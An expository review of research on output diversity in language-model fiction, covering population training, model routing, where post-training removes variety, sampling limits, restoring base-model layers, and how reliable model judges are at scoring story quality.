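$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

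Here $f_n$ is the quality of model $n$, $b_n$ is a list of numbers describing its behavior, and $\ell$ sets how close two models must be to count as similar. If two models each have a quality of 1 and behave identically, their total is 1, so the second adds nothing. The total is nearly 2 if they behave very differently.

Applied as written, the formula can reward a model for getting worse. With five identical models, a small increase in one model's quality raises the first sum by that amount but the penalties by twice as much. Hedayatian and colleagues found that such reversals made training extremely unstable, so their method, RePPO, always gives quality a positive weight.

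They tested RePPO mostly on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, they trained five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to one shared model, to solve mathematics problems. The Vendi score rose from 1.04 to 1.85, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Some adapters presented their solutions as Python code, and others used itemized lists or plain prose. A similar result in fiction might be stories that differ in format but share the same plot.

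Sharing a model takes far less computation and memory than training separate large models, but *POETS* (2026) warns that shared weights can make the members of a population alike again.

Nobody appears to have published work on training a population of fiction-writing models at scale. *NarrativeLoom* (2026) has ten genre personas propose story developments in parallel, but all ten are GPT-4o with different prompts. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains on the styles of four books, including *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, but it aims to match each style rather than find new ones.

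The closest attempt is MoDA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026). It trains one model to play six roles, which the prompt identifies only by number ("You are role 3"). Each role answers the same request and earns a diversity reward equal to the distance between its answer and the nearest of the other five. An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the untrained model's answers to that request. If the prompt leaves out the role, the model gives one standard answer.

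The method increased variety on NoveltyBench, but its effect on quality depended on whether Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| MoDA, no reasoning | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| MoDA, with reasoning | 0.800 | 3.39 |

The paper's main charts show diversity and quality rising together in both settings. But "quality" in those charts is accuracy on general benchmarks, such as school mathematics and factual questions. That accuracy doesn't show whether the creative answers are good.

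One of the paper's examples is a request for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The untrained model names *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's roles name six different books, but four of the titles contain "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

### Combining existing models

A writer could build a population by using several existing models. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. They asked for up to 50 answers per request and measured diversity coverage, which is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the highest possible total. No single model was best for every request, so they trained a router, a small classifier that predicts which model will have the highest coverage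 for each request.

These are the results on real user requests:

| Method | Distinct answers | Average quality of distinct answers | Diversity coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 42.6 | 2.9 | 23.8 |
| Two best models overall | 39.1 | 3.2 | 23.8 |
| Router picks one model | 38.1 | 3.5 | 26.3 |
| Router picks two models | 38.4 | 3.6 | 26.7 |
| Best model for every request | 38.8 | 4.4 | 33.0 |

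The router improved coverage by finding better answers, although it returned fewer distinct ones. The best single model was the tiny OLMo 2 1B, which gave many different answers of low quality. Always combining the two best models had no advantage over using one, and was slightly worse on a second, hand-curated set of prompts. The last row shows how much a perfect router could gain, but finding the best model for each request that way requires running all 18.

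The study supports choosing a model to suit the request. It is weaker evidence for mixing models, since the router usually sends the whole request to one of them. The router also took two to three times as long as the best single model, mostly because it often picked a larger one. All the quality scores came from a single reward model.

Mixing helps only to the extent that the models differ, and they may be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the embedding distance between answers from models that different providers released at around the same time. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the oldest models to below 0.40 for the newest. On 100 real open-ended requests,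 it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They treated each list of uses as one text and didn't control for its length, so a shared format may explain part of the larger drop.

Other studies also find overlap between models. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten models drew their analogies from the same few subject areas. In *IDEAFix* (2026), creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still tended to propose similar digital solutions. However, *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that groups of models scored significantly higher on scientific creativity than their individual members. That benchmark scores research ideas, though, and a group can produce a better idea without producing a wider range of stories.

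A rough calculation shows what mixing can achieve. If a large set contains equal numbers of answers from $m$ models, the average distance between two answers is about

$$\frac{w}{m} + c\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $w$ is the average distance between answers by the same model and $c$ is the average distance between answers by different models. Patel and colleagues' newest models give a $c$ of about 0.32. For $w$, *Forty Shades of Blue* measured 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3-8B on similar requests. Two models would then raise the average distance from 0.13 to about 0.23, and four would raise it to 0.27, but no number of models would raise it above 0.32. That would be a large improvement over one model, at least by this measure. But distance can grow without a new kind of story, as the lighthouses in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment illustrate.

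## Is the lost variety still in the model?

Methods such as verbalized sampling and Gacha Decoding assume that a tuned model can still produce many different good stories if asked in the right way. Other researchers hold that training removed the variety from the model's probabilities, so a better request can't bring it back. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, conclude that changes made only at inference time, while the finished model is writing, can't repair the loss.

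The two sides partly mean different things by a story still being "in" the model. There are at least three claims here:

- **Listing:** the model can name the idea when someone asks for many ideas.
- **Probability:** the model uses the idea reasonably often when someone simply asks for a story.
- **Writing:** the model can turn the idea into a good story.

A model might list a heating oil delivery boy among 32 possible narrators, never choose him unprompted, and still write about him well. That model would only need a better prompt. If it listed him but wrote about him badly, it would need more training.

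### What training does to ordinary samples

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics, programming and contested questions. The versions belong to three lineages that share a base model:

- Think learns from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
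- Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model. It trains on 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, without the reasoning, and then goes through the same two stages.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
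|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think loses nearly all its variety in fine-tuning, while Instruct loses a large share in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since two teachers give a narrower range of answers than many sources. But the lineages also have different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

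Instruct also regained some diversity during fine-tuning, which its overall figure doesn't show. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Further training on broader data restored a median of 40% of that loss, but only about 12% on stories. The new data may have brought back answers the model already had or taught it new ones.

The results for story prompts show what the losses look like in fiction:

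| Model | Lexical diversity | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Wins against the base model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | – |
| Think | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97 |
| Instruct | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97 |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | 0.29–0.40 | 0.52–0.55 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55 |

The tuned models' stories are more similar to each other, though their language is more varied. The base model's low lexical score probably reflects repetition, since the score rose to 0.36 when the sampling temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0.

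GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so some of the base model's variety may be rambling that no reader would miss. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the variety lost because the model made fewer errors from the variety lost among correct answers. They estimate that the latter accounts for less than 10% of the loss on the programming test HumanEval and 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Stories have no answer key, so nobody knows what the share is for them.

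RL-Zero kept its variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. Its training didn't specifically reward good fiction, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning with a literary judge would preserve variety.

### What the researchers tried at inference time

The Think model reasons at length before answering, and that reasoning might lead it to the same plan every time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, which makes the model answer directly. For stories, the embedding distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, an increase equal to about 13% of what training had removed. They report that variety didn't recover on any task.

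Their own results for summaries contradict that:

| Task | Base distance | Think distance | Think distance without reasoning | Think win rate (%) | Think win rate without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2 | 12.5 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8 | 49.6 |

The win rates are against reference summaries. Most of the lost distance between outputs was recovered, but quality fell so sharply that many of the added differences were probably mistakes.

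The OLMo 3 results are good evidence about probability, but the conclusion about inference goes well beyond the tests. Apart from suppressing the reasoning, the researchers only checked how temperature affects the base model. They didn't ask for a list or a distribution, or have a program make random choices. Inference-time methods can recover some variety, since verbalized sampling kept Tülu 3 at 66.8% of its base model's diversity and Gacha Decoding's scores barely changed under greedy decoding.

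Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, came closer to the missing test. They compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as location, genre and imagery. The diversity score is the average entropy of those labels, which is higher when the stories spread more evenly over more labels.

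The tuned models wrote more varied stories when asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one conversation, but they were still less varied than the base models. Larger base models were more varied than smaller ones, whereas larger tuned models were generally less varied.

Springer and colleagues take this as evidence that no prompt will eliminate the collapse, but they didn't try verbalized sampling or the outside randomness that Gacha Decoding relies on. The base model's score is also hard to match, because an incoherent story with an unusual location counts as much toward it as a good story does.

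Their own training method provides better evidence that a model can have more variety than its ordinary answers show. During pretraining, each passage is preceded by short tags giving its topic, location, people and so on. In post-training, the model learns to write a response that fits its tags, but the loss ignores the tags, so training does little to narrow the model's choice of them. When someone asks for a story, the finished model writes tags before the story.

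These are the diversity scores for the 2.5-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Story diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model with ordinary pretraining | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.88 |
| Tag-based training | 8.30 |
| Same tag-trained model, writing without tags | 7.01 |

The last two rows come from the same weights. Most of the variety returns when the model writes tags first, so its absence from stories written without tags doesn't show that training removed it. The result may not apply to existing chatbots, because the models in this experiment learned to use tags in pretraining. When Springer and colleagues introduced tags only in post-training, diversity stayed close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning.

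The small amount of training that can change a model's answer also suggests that models don't simply forget the alternatives. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, a handful of copies of an unusual metaphor were enough to change a fine-tuned model's answer. So little training probably changes the probability of each answer more than it erases knowledge.

### Why temperature and cutoffs fall short

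The simplest way to look for hidden variety is to sample less likely tokens. A higher temperature $T$ narrows the gaps between token probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. A cutoff then removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches $p$. The Antislop sampler uses another cutoff, min-p.

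Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain the failure of these methods by two properties that models lack:

- **Order calibration** means that every token that can lead to a good text ranks above every token that can't.
- **Shape calibration** means that a token's probability is proportional to the number of good texts that continue from it.

Suppose a model has three good options for the next token and 4,000 bad ones, each with a probability of 0.00001. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes the probabilities as follows:

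| Token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely good token | 90% | 31.4% |
| Second good token | 5% | 4.6% |
| Third good token | 1% | 1.6% |
| All 4,000 bad tokens together | 4% | 62.5% |

The rarest good token gains 0.6 percentage points, and the bad tokens together gain more than 58. Each bad token is still very unlikely, but there are thousands of them.

Keeping only the top three tokens would solve the problem in this example, because the order is right. In real models the order is often wrong. The researchers had Qwen3.5-35B start a story with "In", forced it to use a particular next token, and let it finish by always taking the most probable token. A judge then scored the story. These are some of the results:

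| Rank of the forced token | How the story begins | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station 42 | 10 |
| 23,606 | In gone | 7 |
| 35,007 | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |
| 42,273 | In cartoons | 10 |

A cutoff low enough to keep Darth Vader's castle also keeps "In gone", and a strict cutoff removes both. The judge's verdicts on what was good matched human verdicts about 81% of the time.

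An unusual opening isn't enough to make the rest of a story unusual, because the model can go back to its usual choices once sampling returns to normal. Two of these stories, one that begins at Eco-Station 42 and one that begins in cartoons, come from tokens ranked below 10,000, yet both have a character named Elara.

The losses multiply over a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the good texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a similar result for temperature, even for a model that ranks every good token first. They define diversity as the effective number of good texts the model produces, divided by the number that exist. If probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and a text has $m$ points with more than one good continuation, then

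$$\text{diversity} \le e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable share of bad texts and $c(\varepsilon)$ grows as that limit gets stricter. For a text with 20 choices between two good tokens, and at most 5% bad texts, the bound is about 1.3%.

There are about a million such texts, so even 1.3% of them is more than 13,000. The bound concerns wording rather than plots, so those texts could tell one story or many. The small share doesn't by itself mean that a reader will see the same story again.

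Two experiments show that good alternatives remain available. In the first, the researchers restricted the model to tokens they had found to be good for the first two steps, then sampled normally. Embedding diversity reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff, although results varied widely between runs. In the second, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state. A cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full diversity with no invalid answers. The model therefore ranked every valid token above the invalid ones, even though ordinary sampling strongly favored a few states.

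The proofs apply to methods that sample from a fixed set of token probabilities, but a new prompt changes those probabilities. "Houseboat" may be very unlikely after "Write a story", but not after a program has chosen houseboats as the setting and put that in the prompt. The failure of temperature and cutoffs is therefore little evidence that prompting will fail too.

### Putting base-model layers back

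A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and post-training changes their weights. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored some of those layers to their pretrained state. In Llama-3.1-8B, they restored six consecutive layers out of 32. The resulting model needs no new training and takes no extra compute to run.

To choose the layers, they tested every block of consecutive layers on requests such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]". For each model, they picked the block that spread the answers most evenly while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's accuracy on these requests.

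The same choice of layers also worked for creative writing. Across poems, stories and jokes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on average embedding distance rose 42.5% and judged quality fell 2.1%. Qwen's diversity figures for stories are identical to those for poems, although its quality scores differ. This may be a copying error, so the other two models are more reliable evidence for stories. On those, distance rose 34% for Llama and 24% for Gemma, while quality fell 3 to 4%.

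Zhang, Wang and Soh also combined the method with verbalized sampling, but only on short questions such as naming a US national park. The table shows the share of known correct answers that appeared at least once in 128 attempts:

| Model | Tuned model (%) | Verbalized sampling (%) | Restored layers (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 36.5 | 46.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 24.8 | 22.6 | 31.7 |
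| Gemma-2-9B | 9.6 | 19.2 | 30.7 | 36.3 |

Restoring layers added answers even when the model was already using verbalized sampling, so the prompt alone hadn't brought out everything. With both methods, 92.4% of Llama's answers were correct, down from 98.6% for the tuned model.

The restored weights come from the base model, so they could bring back information that tuning had erased. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the missing answers were still in the tuned model. It does show that most of Llama's tuned layers can still work with a more varied set of possibilities. Sahu and colleagues' *CreativeInstruct* fine-tunes a model on text written partly by its base model, so it is also unclear whether that variety was still in the tuned model or came from the base model.

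### Reaching a story and writing it well

A model can also reach an unfamiliar idea and handle it badly. The clearest evidence comes from *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which adds random noise to the model's internal representation of certain special tokens in the prompt, so the same request produces a slightly different input each time. It also fine-tunes the model on prompts that each have several different answers, selected from the outputs of several teacher models. The model can then learn to use the noise to select which kind of answer to give.

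These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit story prompts. Diversity is embedding distance times 100, and model judges scored quality out of 100.

| Version | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Original model with verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with noise while writing | 33.4 | 40.5 |
| PRISM, without noise while writing | 37.7 | 45.4 |
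| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Noise made both models more varied, but it lowered the quality of the ordinary fine-tuned model and raised that of the PRISM model. The same happened with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where noise cut the ordinary fine-tuned model's quality from 41.7 to 35.2. Pushing a model away from its usual stories is therefore not enough to make it write other stories well.

But PRISM can't show that the ability was there before, because the model learned from other models' stories. Verbalized sampling is more informative because it involves no training. It gave the original model slightly more variety than PRISM and raised its quality by six points, so the model could already write a wider range of stories competently, at least by the judges' standards. PRISM's higher quality suggests that training can improve those stories further.

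An idea can appear in a tag-trained model's story without guiding the story. In one of Springer and colleagues' examples, the model writes tags for Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein. The story then introduces a woman named Amira and a mysterious shadow, but calls the pair Mir Hussein and Abbey. If stories were labeled by location, this could count as a fresh setting, though a reader might just find it confusing. A larger model might have handled the same tags better.

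### An experiment that could separate the claims

None of these studies tests listing, probability and writing on the same set of stories. OLMo 3 would suit such a test because its developers have released the model from each stage of training.

Researchers could start by sampling thousands of base-model stories for each of several prompts. Human readers would pick out the good ideas, even where the prose was poor, and reduce each to a one-sentence plot. Every later version of the model would then face three tests on those plots:

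1. **Listing:** ask for long lists of plots, with a program choosing random settings or narrators to vary the requests, and count how many of the base model's plots appear.
2. **Probability:** ask simply for a story thousands of times and count how often each plot appears. Counting finished stories combines all the ways of wording a plot, which the probability of a single text can't do.
3. **Writing:** give the model each plot, ask for a story, and have readers compare it blind with the model's stories on its favorite plots.

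If a plot passed the listing and writing tests but almost never appeared in ordinary stories, a better prompt should be enough to recover it. If the model never listed the plot but wrote it well when given it, an outside source of ideas could help. If the base model could write the plot well but the tuned model couldn't, even when given it, that would be the best evidence that training had removed something.

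The test would also need new plots written by people. If the model handled those just as well, its success might come from general skill at following instructions rather than from anything preserved from its base model. That difference would matter to a developer deciding whether to change the training, though it might not matter to a writer who only wants a good story.

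## Do judge scores show that quality was kept?

Researchers who propose a remedy for sameness usually claim that it adds variety with little or no loss of quality, and they nearly always use a judge to score the quality. Even in the human tests of verbalized sampling, people rated only how different the texts were.

An unchanged average means that the judge rated the new texts about as highly as the old ones. Whether readers would agree depends partly on how the model was made more varied. If it was trained to score well with the same judge, the score may overstate quality. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, used the reward model ArmoRM both to select stories for DivPO training and to grade the results. In one setting, the ArmoRM score rose 39.6% over the original Llama model's, and a count of different words rose 13.6%. The higher ArmoRM score may mean that the stories improved, or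 only that they fit ArmoRM's scoring more closely.

If the variety comes from a new prompt and the judge prefers predictable prose, the judge scores the unusual texts too low rather than too high. In that case, an unchanged score means that quality has improved.

### Three ways to combine quality and variety

Most papers report average quality and average diversity side by side, so readers can't tell whether the good stories are also the varied ones. Sahu and colleagues, for instance, list coherence, fluency and relevance separately from story diversity.

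Suppose one model writes ten lighthouse stories, each with a quality of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2 from each of the others. A second model writes nine such stories and one incoherent text, which has a quality of 0.1 and a distance of 0.9 from the rest.

| Measure | Ten lighthouse stories | Nine stories and one incoherent text |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.20 | 0.34 |
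| Mean distance among texts with a quality of at least 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean distance weighted by quality | 0.128 | 0.117 |

The incoherent text raises the mean distance by 70% and lowers average quality by only 9%, but it gives readers no additional story. Counting variety only among texts above a quality threshold excludes the incoherent text and removes the apparent gain.

A threshold is only as reliable as the judge's scores, so a brilliant but strange story that the judge scored 0.4 would be excluded just like a bad one. Thresholds also differ between papers. Gacha Decoding's threshold depends on each model's own average score, so it is higher for models with higher averages.

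The third option is to score the set as a whole, as the QD score does for an archive. A repeated story then adds little or nothing to the score, but whoever designs the formula has to decide how much quality a new plot is worth, and readers may disagree about that.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, developed a measure that they call effective semantic diversity. For computer programs, the simplest version is the number of different valid programs divided by the number generated. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something, and two programs differ if they give different outputs on the same tests. Stories have no such tests, so the distance between stories $g$ and $g'$ is

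$$d(g,g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\text{Sim}(g,g')\big),$$

where $V$ is quality and $\text{Sim}$ is similarity, both from 0 to 1. The last row of the table above averages this distance over all pairs.

The pairwise formula for programs has a flaw as printed, because it gives a distance of 1 to any pair in which only one program is valid. Replacing one of ten identical valid programs with a broken one therefore raises the score from 0 to 0.2. The story formula avoids this by multiplying the two quality scores.

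Shypula and colleagues tested models from the Llama and Tülu families on 100 story prompts from Reddit. GPT-4.1 mini scored both quality and similarity. The table shows effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Preference-tuned vs. base models | Preference-tuned vs. fine-tuned models |
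|---|---|---|
| Quality | +2.18 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −4.58 | −2.39 |
| Diversity, weighted by quality | +1.53 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning reduced diversity by the usual measures but increased it when the measure also took quality into account. The base models' extra variety apparently included a lot of bad writing.

But the formula weights quality heavily. If quality doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the average distance falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the weighted score still rises from 0.128 to 0.192. Shypula and colleagues also compared the valid programs alone. There, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones, and they scored higher overall only because more of their programs worked. The researchers didn't run this check on stories, so the good stories may also have become more alike.

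Using one judge for both numbers adds another risk, because if GPT-4.1 mini overrates polished prose, the error enters the formula twice. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, call it circular for one language model to rate the similarity of others' outputs, because judges prefer text that resembles their own. They add that no validated replacement exists. Embeddings also have trouble distinguishing ideas. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

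### When the judge picks one draft

Besides grading finished experiments, judges are often used to improve a single answer through best-of-n selection, in which the model writes several drafts and the judge picks one. This can undo the variety that a better prompt produced.

Suppose a model writes five good drafts with different plots, and the judge adds a small bonus for familiarity:

| Draft | Quality | Typicality bonus | Judge's score |
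|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper finds a letter | 8.0 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Two sisters sell their farm | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| A boy delivers heating oil to houseboats | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 |
| A lawyer negotiates with a genie | 8.0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| A clerk takes a census of an empty town | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

The judge picks the lighthouse, although none of the other drafts is worse. If a thousand users make the same request and the drafts are similar each time, they all receive the lighthouse story. Choosing at random would give each plot to a fifth of the users and raise the average quality from 8.0 to 8.08.

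Real judges are less consistent than this. Suppose the drafts are equally good, but the judge gives a bonus only to the typical one. If the judge's random errors have a standard deviation equal to that bonus, the typical draft wins about 49% of the time, still far more than the 20% it would win without the bonus.

Letting the judge choose from more drafts can make the results less varied. If each draft has a 20% chance of being a lighthouse story and the judge always picks a lighthouse story when there is one, 67% of users get one with five drafts and 89% with ten.

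Few experiments have tested whether choosing answers with a judge reduces variety. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) compared single answers with the better of two and found that the ratio of different words to all words did not fall. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermarking method and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. But the test used only two drafts and counted words across different prompts, so a judge that chose the same plot every time for one prompt could have produced the same result.

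A safer design is to use the judge only to reject bad drafts, then pick at random from the rest. The judge's bias toward familiar writing then matters only for drafts that score near the rejection threshold.

### How judges do when people disagree

The largest test of judges on open-ended requests is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 requests that also supplied Gacha Decoding's chat tests. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to 50 of the requests. For another 500 pairs of responses, 25 people said which was better. The paper compares these ratings with scores from six reward models, GPT-4o, and Prometheus, a small open judge.

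Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with the mean human rating was 0.330 for reward models and 0.305 for judges. Scores based on perplexity, which involve no judging at all, did slightly better at 0.361. The averages conceal large differences:

| Scorer | All responses | Responses with similar ratings | Pairs of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.239 |
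| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.404 |
| Skywork 27B reward model, v0.2 | 0.386 | 0.239 | 0.158 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.084 | 0.009 | 0.164 |

The second column leaves out the 152 responses with the most extreme human ratings. Much of the drop in correlation is probably a statistical effect, because any correlation shrinks when the range of ratings does. If ratings follow a bell curve, removing the outer 20% would by itself lower a correlation of 0.434 to about 0.30, close to GPT-4o's actual 0.277. Jiang and colleagues, however, conclude from drops like these that models are worse at judging responses of similar quality.

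The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers chose the similar responses. When they chose the closest 60% within each request, the reward models' average fell only from 0.330 to 0.312, and the judges' from 0.305 to 0.248. When they applied a similar method across all requests at once, the averages fell to 0.178 for the reward models and 0.138 for the judges.

The last column matters more for best-of-n selection because it concerns the choice between two answers to the same request. GPT-4o's 0.239 in that column is a weak basis for choosing which story to show a user.

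Jiang and colleagues also report that models' scores track human ratings less well where people disagree. This result isn't stable either. For the 60 most contested responses, the judges' average correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.121 to 0.326, depending on how the researchers measured disagreement.

Even a perfect prediction of the average reader rating would not show how much readers disagree. A story that half the readers rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same average as a story that everyone rates 3, but the first may be the kind of story a more varied model should produce.

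### Expert readers and model judges

Infinity-Chat consists mostly of short requests, such as slogans and metaphors, and its raters were ordinary internet users, whose preferences often differ from those of expert fiction readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares studies that reached opposite conclusions about AI writing. Lay readers often preferred AI texts, sometimes even to Shakespeare, while literary experts favored professional human writers. The paper attributes part of this disagreement to different types of reader. One type, mostly lay readers, gives the most weight to accessible text and rich language. A judge that matches one audience's preferences could therefore misjudge what another audience values.

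*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 scored stories on a test of creative writing. The models' scores were almost uncorrelated with experts' scores. Those models are old, and the experts agreed only moderately among themselves (a kappa of 0.41).

A newer example concerns literature reviews rather than fiction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts first, but a Qwen judge rated the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the Elo scale used in chess, this gap means the judge would prefer the human draft about once in 280,000 comparisons.

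None of these studies tests deliberately unusual stories, which is the case that matters most here. The closest evidence comes from Tutone and colleagues, who found that a judge's originality scores fell as stories became less predictable.

### A claimed gain that didn't hold up

Human ratings don't settle whether quality was kept if researchers analyze them badly. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presented min-p, the cutoff that the Antislop sampler uses, as a way to increase both quality and diversity. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

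Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined the data from the human study by Nguyen and colleagues. That study had compared min-p with top-p and ordinary sampling, but Nguyen and colleagues' paper left out the scores for ordinary sampling, a third of the total. They had also pooled all the settings, including one with a poorly chosen top-p cutoff, into a single test.

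The reanalysis compared min-p with each of the two other methods at three temperatures, separately for quality and diversity, making 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five, but only one remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the written comments, more participants preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

The model judge's results had problems too. Nguyen and colleagues reported win rates against ordinary sampling of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. The min-p figure was the higher of two results, while the top-p figure was the lower of two. The higher results were 52.01% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p, and the lower results were 50.14% and 50.07%. The paper gave no margins of error, and min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p.

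Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study. Min-p did better than the other methods only in some settings, where its quality and diversity scores were lower than in other available settings. Schaeffer and colleagues note that min-p may still help at high temperatures and that new evidence could change their conclusion.

The weak evidence affected later work. Jiang and colleagues found that with min-p, 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and cited this to argue for changes to training. But if min-p never increased diversity, we can infer little from its failure about better prompts or other methods used while the model is writing.

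### What judges are good for

Judges are more reliable on narrow questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people reached 88% of the agreement among people on the quality of the answers, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective questions. Whether a story is complete or funny is a narrower question than whether it is good. On labels like these, the judge used to train DivLM agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another.

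Model judges also make large experiments affordable. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) had four models score 12,000 translations. Bilingual literary readers for that job would be scarce and expensive. The judges agreed 88.9% of the time on which system was better. They agreed much less on individual translations, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.36 to 0.62. If there are no ties, two judges with those correlations would put 68 to 81% of translation pairs in the same order.

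Random errors in judges' scores mostly cancel over hundreds of stories, which helps explain why the survey of story generation found judges good at ranking systems but weak on single stories. Adding more stories or judges to an experiment doesn't remove a preference for familiar prose that the judges share.

Consistency among evaluators has the same limit. *SAGE* (2026) reports over 94% agreement among model evaluators interpreting literature, but doesn't establish whether that holds across different model families. Evaluators built on similar models could agree because they make the same mistakes.

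### What a convincing test would need

The test should show readers whole sets of stories in random order, say five from each method for the same prompt, without telling them which method wrote which set. They would mark which stories they were glad to have read, count how many are meaningfully different, and choose the set they'd rather keep. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos ran a similar test in which people rated sets of five, but one of the methods they compared rarely finished its stories. Both experts and ordinary readers should take part, and the results should show the spread of ratings as well as the average.

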